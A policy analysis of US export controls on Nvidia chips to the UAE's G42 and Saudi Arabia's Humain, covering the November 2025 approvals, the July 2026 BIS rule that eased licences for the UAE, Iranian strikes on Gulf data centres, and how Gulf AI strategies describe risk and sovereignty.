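On 19 November, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The US and Saudi Arabia also signed a strategic AI partnership that includes supplying Saudi Arabia with advanced chips, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*.

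The statement says the approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not specify them. It adds that BIS will monitor compliance and "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests some details were still unsettled when the department announced the approvals.

Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that people familiar with the deals declined to describe the conditions, but said that the wider agreements with each government include terms against diverting technology to hostile countries. Other likely terms have to be inferred from earlier licences, company promises and BIS's normal practice.

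| Term | Evidence | Did it apply to the November approvals? |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent per company | Commerce Department | Yes |
| Security measures, reports to BIS and continued monitoring | Commerce Department | Yes, but the details are secret |
| No diversion to hostile countries | Hawkins' sources | Yes, through the agreements between governments |
| No Huawei equipment | Public promises by both companies | Unknown; the licences may or may not repeat the promises |
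| Inspections on site | BIS's normal practice | Very likely |
| No access for staff of Chinese organisations | Microsoft's 2024 licence | Inference, but likely |
| No model training for customers from embargoed countries | Microsoft's 2024 licence | Inference, but likely |
| Checks on every customer | Microsoft's agreement with G42 | Inference; Humain is not a party to that agreement |

The last three inferences rest on the same argument. BIS imposed the access and training conditions on an American company, and G42 accepted the customer checks in order to work with one. BIS had less reason to trust G42 and Humain, so it probably asked at least as much of them. This argument could fail if the administration relaxed its standards between 2024 and 2025, or if the governments' agreements have replaced licence conditions.

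The approvals were small compared with the companies' plans. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute estimates that one gigawatt can power about 500,000 such chips, or 2 kilowatts each. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need 70 megawatts. A more generous allowance of 2.9 kilowatts per chip for cooling, networking and other overheads raises that to about 100 megawatts. The chips would therefore use 7% to 10% of Stargate UAE's capacity and at most 2% of the whole campus's.

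Early press reports of the May deal had put G42's share at about 100,000 chips a year, nearly three times what it received. On the day of the approvals, Humain announced a plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United States. Its approval covered less than 6% of them.

Small batches also make conditions easier to enforce, because a company that has 35,000 chips and wants 565,000 more has a strong reason to comply.

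### Strict conditions and the risk of delay

Supporters of strict conditions note that the UAE remained a close economic partner of China and kept military ties with it. Some officials in the Trump administration had warned that chips or AI systems in the Gulf could end up helping China's military. Licensing also gives Washington its best chance to set terms, since a buyer that already has the chips has less reason to accept new conditions. BIS might never learn about a stolen copy of a model's weights, let alone recover it.

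Opponents of slow or harsh controls argue that they could send Gulf buyers to Chinese suppliers. Smith warned the administration about this in 2025, and The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (November 2024), by Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley, describes the same danger from an overprotective policy. If Huawei built Abu Dhabi's data centres, the United States would have no licence conditions to enforce there. Soliman adds that newer chips soon surpass the most advanced ones, so each month of delay lowers the value of what the buyer gets.

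G42's behaviour suggests that the danger of a switch to Chinese chips was real but smaller than sellers of American technology implied. The company gave up Chinese suppliers in 2023, before it had any guarantee of American chips, and it kept waiting for a licence through most of 2025. It evidently valued Nvidia's chips enough to accept a long delay. Smith also had a stake in the argument, since Microsoft wanted to sell more computing power in the UAE. The danger would grow if Chinese chips improved or if a Gulf government decided that Washington might never approve enough American ones.

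Soliman asks the Commerce Department to publish its security requirements so that companies can prepare before they apply. This could resolve part of the disagreement without weakening any safeguard, because rules on who may rent chips, unlike a data centre's guard rota, would not help thieves. An operator that knew the rules could write them into its contracts a year in advance, and outsiders could judge whether BIS was treating G42 and Humain alike.

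Gulf officials presented the conditions as proof of trust. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said the approval reflected the confidence behind the two countries' work on technology and national security. Peng Xiao promised that G42 would match in the United States what it built at home, "maintaining symmetry and trust at every layer". Neither statement mentioned China or described the possible consequences of a security failure. The common reading is partly right about Gulf officials' public language, since they needed a reputation for reliability to keep receiving chips. But their companies accepted duties based on treating AI as a matter of military power.

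### Did any condition concern the safety of models?

The controls were meant partly to prevent catastrophic harm. BIS wrote in 2023 that advanced chips could help a country develop weapons of mass destruction, partly by training AI models that improve weapon design. US officials also warned that AI could make it easier to engineer chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The UAE's AI charter and SDAIA's ethics principles describe what could go wrong much less directly.

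The known conditions deal with that harm by keeping chips and computing power away from China and other adversaries. They restrict who may own the hardware, enter the building or train a model there, but not what a model may do for an approved customer. Someone with a clean record and a valid account would pass the customer check, and if they asked a model in Abu Dhabi for help with a pathogen, no known condition would require the model to refuse.

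The Diffusion Rule's controls on weights came closer to addressing the risks of the models themselves, because they applied to models above a certain size. But they restricted only where the weights could go. A developer could have complied fully while its dangerous model gave bad advice to users in an approved country.

Only the Microsoft agreement contains anything broader, a "responsible AI" clause that might require tests for dangerous abilities or might cover only bias and transparency. A promise to meet US standards does not settle which, because the United States had no general, binding safety standard for AI models in these years. Microsoft and G42 also founded a Responsible AI Future Foundation in Abu Dhabi in February 2025, but its stated work is research and ethical frameworks, not approving models.

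Hardware security can still make models safer by protecting their weights from theft. Microsoft uses its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Running a model requires loading its weights onto the chips, so Microsoft's Emirati data centres almost certainly hold weights that a hostile state would like to steal. Guards, access limits and customer checks help to protect them. G42's safety framework calls for similar protection once a model becomes dangerous enough, and a licence could make that protection compulsory as long as BIS can refuse the next shipment.

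BIS could have gone further by requiring each company to test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, and to report the results before receiving more chips. G42 had written such a test into its framework nine months before the approvals. There is no public sign that BIS made the test a condition of G42's approval or asked Humain to adopt one.

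## The lifting of licence conditions for the UAE and the attacks on data centres

BIS stopped requiring licences for G42's orders less than eight months after approving the company's first chips. It announced the change on 10 July 2026, with immediate effect, and published the full text in the Federal Register four days later as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). By then Iran had struck several American-owned data centres in the Gulf.

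### What the July rule changed

BIS sorts countries into groups that help determine how easily American goods can be exported to them. The UAE had been in Country Group D:3, because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and in D:4, because of concerns about missile technology. BIS removed it from both and added it to Country Group A:5, the list of close partners. The UAE is the first Arab country on that list, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). The change also makes it easier to sell the country some military equipment, satellites and drone technology.

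Companies based in an A:5 country can normally buy advanced chips without a licence. BIS kept the chip licence requirement for the UAE but exempted a list of buyers.

| Buyer in the UAE | Licence for advanced chips? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Does not cover state-owned companies, contractors or grantees |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42 | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
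| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
| MGX | Yes | BIS intends to "favorably review" applications |
| All other companies | Yes | They can apply to join the list |

BIS is relying partly on a paragraph of the AI Diffusion Rule to keep the requirement for everyone else. The Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025 but has never repealed it, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains.

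A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which can review ordinary licence applications, have no stated role. BIS has not said what an applicant must submit beyond the general requirements for advisory opinions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

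### The reasons BIS gave

Most of the reasons BIS gives concern the alliance. It cites decades of joint work against Iran and the armed groups Iran supports, and says the UAE "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the war on Iran. It also calls the UAE the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and puts Emirati investment in the United States at over $1 trillion.

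BIS also praises the UAE's own export controls and notes that an American export control officer works with Emirati authorities against smuggling. Of the reasons BIS gives, only this one bears directly on whether the chips will be safe, and it concerns goods that cross a border. BIS does not discuss customers who use the chips over the internet, the theft of model weights, or what a model might help someone do. It presents the war as proof that the UAE is a good partner but does not mention that Iran had attacked data centres in the country.

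### One G42 order, before and after

Suppose G42 orders 10,000 GB300 chips from an American supplier for a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

| Step | Before 10 July 2026 | Since 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The supplier applies to BIS for a licence | The supplier checks that G42 and any other end user are on the list |
| Review | BIS and other departments have 90 days, plus time for inspections and assurances | None |
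| Quantity | The order counts towards G42's limit of 35,000 | No limit |
| Security and reporting | G42 must meet the conditions of the licence | There is no licence to attach conditions to |
| Chinese customers | The licence probably restricts their access and bans training models for them | The supplier needs a licence only for certain uses and users |
| If G42 misbehaves | BIS can revoke the licence or refuse the next one | BIS can take G42 off the list or let its approval expire |

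The duties in the fifth row come from Part 744 of the export regulations, which still applies to every buyer on the list. A supplier needs a licence if the chips are going to a company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. It also needs one if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the chips to train AI models for a Chinese company and that the models are for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

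The remaining rule on training leaves a lot out. Part 744, as Covington describes it, would not require a licence if a Chinese carmaker rented G42's servers to train a model for civilian cars. The terms Microsoft reportedly accepted in 2024 banned training for anyone from an embargoed country, whatever the purpose. The remaining rule also does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents the servers to run a finished model.

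The rule requires "all end users" to be on the list, by which BIS probably means whoever receives the hardware. The carmaker's absence from the list therefore probably doesn't rule out the exemption. If everyone who rented computing time were an end user, G42 could serve only the Emirati government and a few American companies without a licence, and the exemption would be nearly useless to a cloud company.

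The conditions on chips G42 already held have probably lapsed along with the licence requirement. G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size by July.

G42 may have kept its safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that American officials at a March 2026 meeting praised the company's progress on a "Regulated Technology Environment", its system for handling controlled technology. Systems like this will probably shape what Washington expects of other Gulf companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). G42's contract with Microsoft also has security terms that do not depend on a BIS licence. G42 has a strong reason to behave well until 6 April 2027, when BIS could let its approval expire, a deadline the eight American companies do not face.

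### Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's case against the rule

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy set out the most detailed criticism in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). They argue that BIS had used licence conditions to limit Chinese companies' remote access to Emirati data centres, so exempting G42 from licences removed those limits. They also think model weights may be harder to protect from theft, because the US government now has less legal authority in the Gulf and can see less of what happens there.

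Both points fit the text of the rule, though the second is less certain. American companies that keep their models in Abu Dhabi have their own reasons to guard the weights, and the rule does not stop them from demanding protection by contract. But a company buys security according to its own likely losses, and if a hostile state stole a very capable model, other people could suffer much more than the developer.

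The three critics also found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia in return. BIS points to the UAE's promise of matching investment in American data centres, but the UAE made that promise in May 2025. The critics think the administration gave away control over computing power, which may become one of America's most valuable sources of influence.

The claim that "State-backed Emirati companies like G42" can now buy millions of chips is overstated. Only G42 and Core42 can buy them without licences, and the exemption for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations.

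Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, makes a similar criticism in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. He says the UAE has been a great partner on Iran but has not necessarily shown that it can keep a data centre secure. His distinction applies to most of the reasons BIS gave.

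### The Trump family's crypto company

Shortly before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who chairs G42 and MGX, bought a stake of about $500 million in World Liberty Financial. The families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, founded the cryptocurrency company. MGX later used the company's digital currency, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance, which brought the new currency a lot of business.

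Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the July rule "corrupt". She put Tahnoun's stake at 49% and, citing Trump's financial disclosure, said he had made $263 million from the deal. Other Senate Democrats joined her in asking for hearings on whether the money had influenced policy on chips and arms sales. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story, reports these charges but notes that the rule itself contains no evidence that the investment affected the decision.

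Such evidence would be unlikely to appear in a published regulation, so little can be concluded from its absence. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, had already answered a similar charge about the 2025 approvals. In a report carried by MEXC, he says it assumes that the UAE got technology it would otherwise have been refused, "which is totally not true because we want to export AI chips".

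Helberg's answer is plausible for the decision to sell chips, since the administration also approved sales to Humain. It is less convincing for the July rule, which gave Tahnoun's companies better terms than other Gulf buyers. The UAE's help in the war could explain that difference without any corruption. But Tahnoun also owns part of the president's family business, and only an investigation with access to internal records could show whether the better terms were due to the UAE's help or to that stake.

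### How the UAE and its supporters reply

Saeed Al Hajeri, an Emirati minister of state, said the decision reflected international confidence in the country's export controls, according to Ata. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, went further and argued that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He emphasised at an event that controls on sensitive technology must be "verified" (U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*). That is a good standard, but licence reports were one of the main ways BIS could verify anything at G42.

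Another argument for sending more chips is strategic. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the rivalry with China as a "compute marathon" that the country with the most computing power will win, and says the United States needs partners abroad to stay ahead. On this view, slow licences leave the United States with less capacity than it could have had. But the argument depends on Gulf data centres working for the American side. If Chinese companies can rent time in them, some of the extra capacity helps China.

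The UAE's most important reported promise is that G42 will become an American company, owned mostly by American investors. The Wall Street Journal reported the plan, citing people familiar with the talks, according to The Jerusalem Post. BIS mentions the plan in the rule but, as Morgan Lewis points out, does not define what it means to "become" a US company. Moving the headquarters to Delaware might be enough, or BIS might expect American owners to control the board.

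The change could restore some of the lost oversight. US export rules restrict what "US persons" may do anywhere, including supporting some AI training for Chinese companies. An American G42 would probably have to follow those restrictions, whereas now the clearest duties fall on its suppliers. But the restrictions cover only military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, so the Chinese carmaker could still be a customer.

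### Saudi Arabia and Congress by December 2026

Saudi Arabia gained nothing from the July rule and remains under the older licensing system. Humain's main known allowance is still the November 2025 approval for 35,000 GB300s, at least some of which it received in December 2025. In October 2026 it announced plans with Nvidia for about 27,000 more chips, starting that quarter, with larger deployments from mid-2027, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026). The 27,000 chips would fit within the allowance only if Humain had used less than a quarter of it and the new chips were no more powerful than GB300s.

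Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template if Washington upgrades other Gulf partners. The three critics in Just Security doubt that a rule favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel can last. If Saudi Arabia got the same terms, Humain, its main AI company, would probably have to join a list, and would no longer be subject to the American conditions that now bind it more tightly than any Saudi text does.

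Congress has not reversed the change. In November, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged it to pass several bills on chip controls, including the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wanted chip controls in the annual defence policy bill. The departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had given them a new opportunity to push for controls. But an analyst told Hancock that Congress has limited direct power because the executive branch controls export licences. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. This would help against smuggling, but it would not stop Chinese customers from renting chips that stay in Abu Dhabi.

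Morgan Lewis reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress on the day the Emirati rule was published that the administration does not plan a general replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Iranian strikes on data centres

American rules were meant to stop people from stealing chips and models or using them in secret, but in March 2026 Iran showed that an enemy could also blow up the data centres that house them.

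The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran retaliated against the Gulf states. Early in the war, Iran hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and an Oracle site in Dubai, according to Briefs' *Iran Hits AI Data Centers In The Gulf As Investment Decisions Slow* (2026). It also struck Amazon's facilities in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening Stargate UAE. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again. Just Security reported in July that the company's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March.

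Data centres are easy targets. Fortune's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) explains that their fences, cameras and guards are there to stop spies and saboteurs on the ground, while their cooling units, generators and gas turbines stand in the open. An attacker who destroys enough of the cooling can shut down the whole site without hitting any servers. A larger campus is also easier to find and harder to move, so the scale that attracts customers to Stargate UAE also makes it an attractive target for Iran.

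Ordinary residents depend on these data centres too. Marks, in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, mentions renewals, utility payments and traffic fines among the digital services that were exposed to Iranian missiles. The UAE plans to use AI agents for half of its federal government's work. That would make a long outage much worse, because a ministry that had retrained or reassigned its clerks could not easily go back to paper.

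### What the war does to the cost of a data centre

Before the war, it took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE, compared with about two years in the United States. Speed was one of the Gulf's main advantages. Two of the three critics had published a model of data centre economics, and in Just Security they use it to estimate what the war has changed. They assume:

- a delay of six months;
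- a 10% rise in construction costs, not counting computer equipment;
- war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending each year.

On these assumptions, which they call relatively conservative, building in the UAE would probably bring lower returns than building in the United States.

In the following example, which uses invented figures, delay matters more than insurance. Suppose a data centre costs $4 billion, including $1 billion for everything except computer equipment, and would bring in $1 billion a year. Construction would cost another $100 million, and insurance would cost about $20 million a year. The six-month delay would push back $500 million of income and turn a two-month lead over the United States into a four-month lag.

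The insurance figure may be too low. If a strike destroyed the whole site, a 0.5% premium would cover the insurer's average losses only when the annual chance of a strike was at most 1 in 200. Iran hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain twice in five months. Most strikes do only partial damage, which lowers the fair premium, but insurers seem very unlikely to offer such a low price during the war. Some may not offer cover at all. Scroll.in reports that companies planning data centres in the UAE have found that standard commercial policies exclude acts of war.

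Problems in the United States could also change the comparison. A recent Gallup poll found that 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their local area, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), and shortages of grid capacity and equipment may delay American projects. If those projects also took six months longer, the UAE would keep its two-month lead, but it would still have the extra costs.

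Other analysts think investors have overreacted. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* notes that the Gulf is well placed to serve users around the Mediterranean, in East Africa and in South Asia with little network delay. Satellite images suggest that work on Stargate UAE has continued. But the war also threatens the funding and staffing of such projects. Goldman Sachs projected that a long conflict could shrink the Emirati economy by about 5% and the Saudi one by about 3%, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. The UAE is more exposed to staff leaving, because by one estimate only around 15% of its AI talent studied in the country, compared with over half in Saudi Arabia.

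### Had any Gulf strategy named this risk?

None of the main Emirati or Saudi AI texts appears to have warned that a foreign state might bomb a data centre. The UAE's 2031 strategy came closest when it warned about dependence on software, but that warning concerned cyberwarfare. Saudi Arabia's 2020 strategy counted a single national data bank as a strength. G42's safety framework covers theft of a model's weights but not destruction of the servers that hold them.

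The common reading of Gulf documents holds up well here. Officials who saw threats to AI systems mostly as hacking had little reason to think about air defence. But judging by the known licence conditions, which concern diversion, espionage and access, the Americans seem to have overlooked it too. The danger was foreseeable. Iran and its allies had attacked Gulf oil facilities for years, and Marks notes that Winter-Levy and Chris Chivvis had already warned about drones in the Washington Post.

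The idea of sovereign AI may have made the risk of attack harder to see. Data centres in the UAE protect the country from a foreign supplier's decisions, but they are within range of its neighbours' missiles. The "virtual data embassies" that the UAE and France discussed in 2025 might have reduced this danger by keeping some systems abroad, though that was not their stated purpose.

### What has changed since March 2026

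Government AI policy has changed less since the strikes than one might expect. The Emirati AI security policy and the Saudi draft cybersecurity guidelines both date from July 2026, four months after the first strikes. Both mainly address cyber threats, though their resilience provisions could help after any kind of attack. Officials may have written most of both documents before the war. Neither is known to require distant backup sites, protected cooling equipment or limits on how much computing power one campus may hold.

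The World Economic Forum article *When data centres become targets* (Jabbour, 2026) argues that governments should treat AI infrastructure as critical infrastructure. For the UAE, this could mean deciding which services must survive the loss of a data centre and paying to run them in two places. It could also mean defending data centres against air attack, which would use interceptors that cities and power stations also need.

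Companies have mostly said that their plans have not changed. G42 said its "conviction has only deepened", according to The Next Web, and Humain and Amazon also kept their plans. *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026) reports that Nvidia said the same in October about its work in the region. All four have invested heavily in the Gulf, so they would be reluctant to say otherwise. But Pure DC, a data centre developer, paused some investment decisions. The Next Web expects future sites to need stronger buildings and anti-drone systems, which will make them slower and more expensive to build.

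Spreading computing power across countries is the clearest practical response, although it began before the war. G42 has built four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown*, and MGX has put more money into a data centre project in Paris. Investors expect Europe to benefit as businesses store their data in more places.

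American policy could still slow construction in the Gulf. In November, Trump threatened to tax companies that build abroad. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes the threat as a new risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region. Four months earlier, his administration had made it easier for eight American companies to put chips in data centres in the UAE.

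## Why Gulf governments describe risk this way

The UAE and Saudi Arabia belong to the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a bloc of six monarchies with broadly similar AI policies. Researchers comparing these policies find many plans for growth and skills, many ethical principles and few binding rules. At least six explanations could account for this pattern, and they lead to different predictions.

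### What the comparative studies found

In *AI Governance in the GCC States*, Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens analysed six national strategies and related policies from 2018 to 2024. They used two theories, one about how problems, ready-made policies and political opportunities combine to put an issue on a government's agenda, and one about who takes part in governing. They call the governments' approach "soft regulation" because it relies on strategies and ethical principles.

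*AI in the national* deals more directly with danger. It sorts the contents of five Arab strategies into six themes, four about benefits and two about harms. The two harms are job loss and "AI getting out of control". Under the second, the UAE's entry covers slow regulation, cyberwarfare and dependence on software, while the Saudi entry is little more than a statement that AI creates threats and needs regulation. None of the five entries describes a machine that resists the people running it.

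The study is a rough guide. Its abstract lists Morocco, but its dataset has Jordan instead, and its method section both includes and excludes Saudi Arabia. It also leaves the Saudi entry for job losses blank, although SDAIA listed automation among its challenges.

*Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (2025) measures how prominent certain terms are in the six strategies and inventories 47 AI initiatives. Qatar (0.50) and Bahrain (0.49) score highest on privacy, supposedly because they were still writing their privacy rules. This is doubtful because both had data protection laws before they published their strategies, while the UAE and Saudi Arabia did not. Word counts can show what officials chose to discuss, but they are poor evidence of their reasons.

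### Six explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Officials put trust and reputation first and avoid costly rules | Naming severe risks turns out not to deter investors |
| Position | Countries that buy and host AI write about its use and about dependence | Other buyers work on dangerous models too |
| Borrowing | Gulf texts share the contents and gaps of foreign templates | Drafters drop severe harms that a template includes |
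| Age | Texts written after ChatGPT cover larger dangers | Later texts cover much the same harms |
| Political order | Officials leave out harm by their own state | Officials restrict what the state may do |
| Reliance on Washington | Officials leave chip security to US licences | The same gaps existed before the licences |

Several of these could be true at once, so the useful question is which parts of the pattern each one explains.

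### Investment

Good evidence supports the investment explanation. The UAE planned its safety seal as part of a reputation programme, and Saudi Arabia promised AI businesses the world's most welcoming laws. *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) describes a long-term Emirati strategy to improve the country's international image, partly by hosting global events.

The wish to attract investment explains the lack of binding rules better than it explains the silence about catastrophe. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from AI, in 2023, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 five months later. G42 published its threshold for biological weapons risk in February 2025, and OpenAI and Nvidia joined it in Stargate UAE that May. Talk of catastrophic risk evidently did not deter these investors. They might have objected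 to a regulator with the power to stop a model's release, which would explain why these commitments never became law.

### Age and position, with Britain as a comparison

The age of the two main strategies explains some of their omissions, but later Gulf texts did not turn to catastrophic risk either. According to the workforce study, Oman (2023), Bahrain (2024) and Kuwait (2024) turned to ethics guidelines, training grants and the redesign of public jobs. The UAE's 2024 charter had less on deception and human override than the country's 2022 guidelines. Saudi Arabia's 2026 framework did add coverage of general-purpose models, so the age of the Saudi strategy explains part of what it left out.

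Early AI strategies could have said more about risk, as Britain's did. Published in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, it said that the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously. Britain later set up a state institute that tests leading models for dangerous abilities.

Fear of depending on foreign AI and a standard list of national ambitions are common well beyond the Gulf. British officials and researchers share some of the Gulf's worries. *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, wants the country to have AI that foreigners cannot cut off. More than 60 countries have published AI strategies, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem* (2026), which urges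 governments to move past generic templates.

A country that buys most of its AI can still work on severe risks if its government wants to. Kenya has no company comparable to Google DeepMind, yet it was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Britain is an imperfect test of whether a country's position in the AI market explains how it describes risk, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

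Their roles help explain why G42 and the two governments wrote different kinds of rules. G42 trains models and wrote rules about what those models can do, while government officials mostly oversee users and wrote rules about how people use AI. The Technology Innovation Institute is the exception, since it also trains models but has not published a safety framework.

### Borrowing

Gulf officials have openly drawn on outside standards and advice. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, SDAIA, analysed global and domestic standards before it wrote its ethics principles, according to Saudi Gazette. Oliver Wyman's *How KSA Is Using Generative AI To Transform Its Economy* describes a report on generative AI that SDAIA wrote with a consultancy. Riyadh also hosts an AI ethics centre that UNESCO recognises, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Supports Saudi Arabia’s Leadership in Shaping Global AI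 Ethics*.

Borrowing accounts well for the form of the Saudi texts, including risk tiers like those the European Commission proposed and rules close to UNESCO's. It does not explain why the published examples from SDAIA's 2026 framework leave out several of the most severe harms in the MIT repository, the framework's probable model. SDAIA's staff, or the lawyers who summarised their work, chose which harms to keep.

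### When too little AI is the danger

Gulf officials stress the risk of depending on foreign providers, which the common reading leaves out. Khaled Alnuaimi, the Emirati specialist whom Ghaith interviewed, defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to develop, use and govern AI with its own infrastructure, data, talent and research institutions. He says sovereign AI reduces exposure to supply-chain problems and keeps the systems behind critical infrastructure under domestic oversight.

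In this account, the harm is a sudden loss of service, or a system that officials cannot adapt to local language and law. A foreign company or government causes the harm, and the state suffers it. A company can reduce the risk from a biased hiring tool by using less AI, but a government worried about dependence has to build or acquire more. A minister who accepts this argument will see a delayed data centre as a danger in itself, and will want strong reasons for any safety rule that causes delay.

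The worry about depending on foreign AI is reasonable. Haefner (2026) argues in *AI's biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency* that too many executives choose models without asking who ultimately controls them. A company that builds its work around a foreign platform can lose access if another country's government cuts it off. AB magazine reports that Arabic speakers and Muslims can also run into language and cultural problems with ChatGPT and its Chinese rival DeepSeek. Humain presents its own Arabic chatbot as part of a "mission to build sovereign AI".

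How much sovereignty the Gulf states have gained depends on the definition. Alnuaimi contrasts sovereign AI with relying "entirely" on outsiders, so his definition allows some foreign help. The National (2026) gives a stricter definition, under which a country governs its own security with digital tools and does not have to rely on another nation. No Gulf state meets this stricter definition. Aleria, which calls itself a sovereign AI company, agreed in March 2026 to build with Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips (The National, 2026).

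Researchers at Stanford University found the same problem in many countries. Chang (2026) reports in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* that packages from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often give governments more control over where their systems are located and whose law applies, but not over the underlying technology.

Even legal control over data can be incomplete. The Emirati telecoms company e& and Amazon launched the UAE Sovereign Launchpad, a cloud meant to keep sensitive data out of reach of foreign jurisdictions, including allies, according to The Jerusalem Post. But *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* explains that the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand records from US-headquartered operators wherever the servers are. The Launchpad's protection therefore depends partly on whether Amazon can read the data stored there.

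These records include the questions that people ask an AI system. If a national oil company uses a foreign-run model to plan its trading, its questions could reveal its production forecasts and the prices it is hedging against. A ministry that asks the model to plan for a blockade reveals that it is preparing for one. Gulf officials emphasise the risk to sovereignty more than any other, but according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, no Gulf state has publicly identified this exposure as part of that risk.

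The war also revealed that Gulf governments were hosting part of the American war effort. CSIS reports that the same Amazon infrastructure that supported Gulf banks and civil services was processing targeting data for American military operations. Nobody had meaningfully consulted the Gulf governments before the strikes began.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia could reduce their dependence on suppliers by bargaining together. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) recommends that Gulf states build national computing capacity quickly and then link it across the region. So far the two countries have mostly competed, which leaves each with less leverage.

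### Surveillance by the state

The political systems of the UAE and Saudi Arabia best explain how the two governments treat surveillance when they describe AI risk. A government that faces no competitive national elections has little reason to describe itself as a source of harm, or to create an institution that could say so.

Both states use AI to watch public places. Riyadh's municipality has installed more than 1,600 AI cameras in parks and squares to detect "unsafe or irregular behavior", according to Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf*. In Dubai, a system called Oyoon analyses video from partners, including malls and hotels, to detect and predict crimes. The think tank points out that facial recognition makes more errors with darker-skinned women, and that migrants, who make up 88% of the UAE's population, would find it hard to seek redress.

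*The Gulf's Smart City Future is Built on Total Surveillance*, by the European human rights group ECDHR, says these surveillance systems have no independent audits and no procedure for challenging an error. The UAE's 2022 guidelines would help with errors if police followed them. But a camera that correctly identifies a government critic has made no error, and better testing would only make it more dangerous to that person.

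There is stronger evidence that the two states punish critics than that AI helps them do it. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* gives the country 28 points out of 100 for internet freedom and describes surveillance and arrests over peaceful online activity. In 2025 an Emirati court upheld the convictions of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents, according to *World Report 2026*. One prominent defendant, Ahmed Mansoor, had been convicted partly on the basis of his emails and WhatsApp messages. The US State Department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* also describes extensive Emirati hacking and surveillance, but that passage quotes Freedom House, so it adds little independent evidence.

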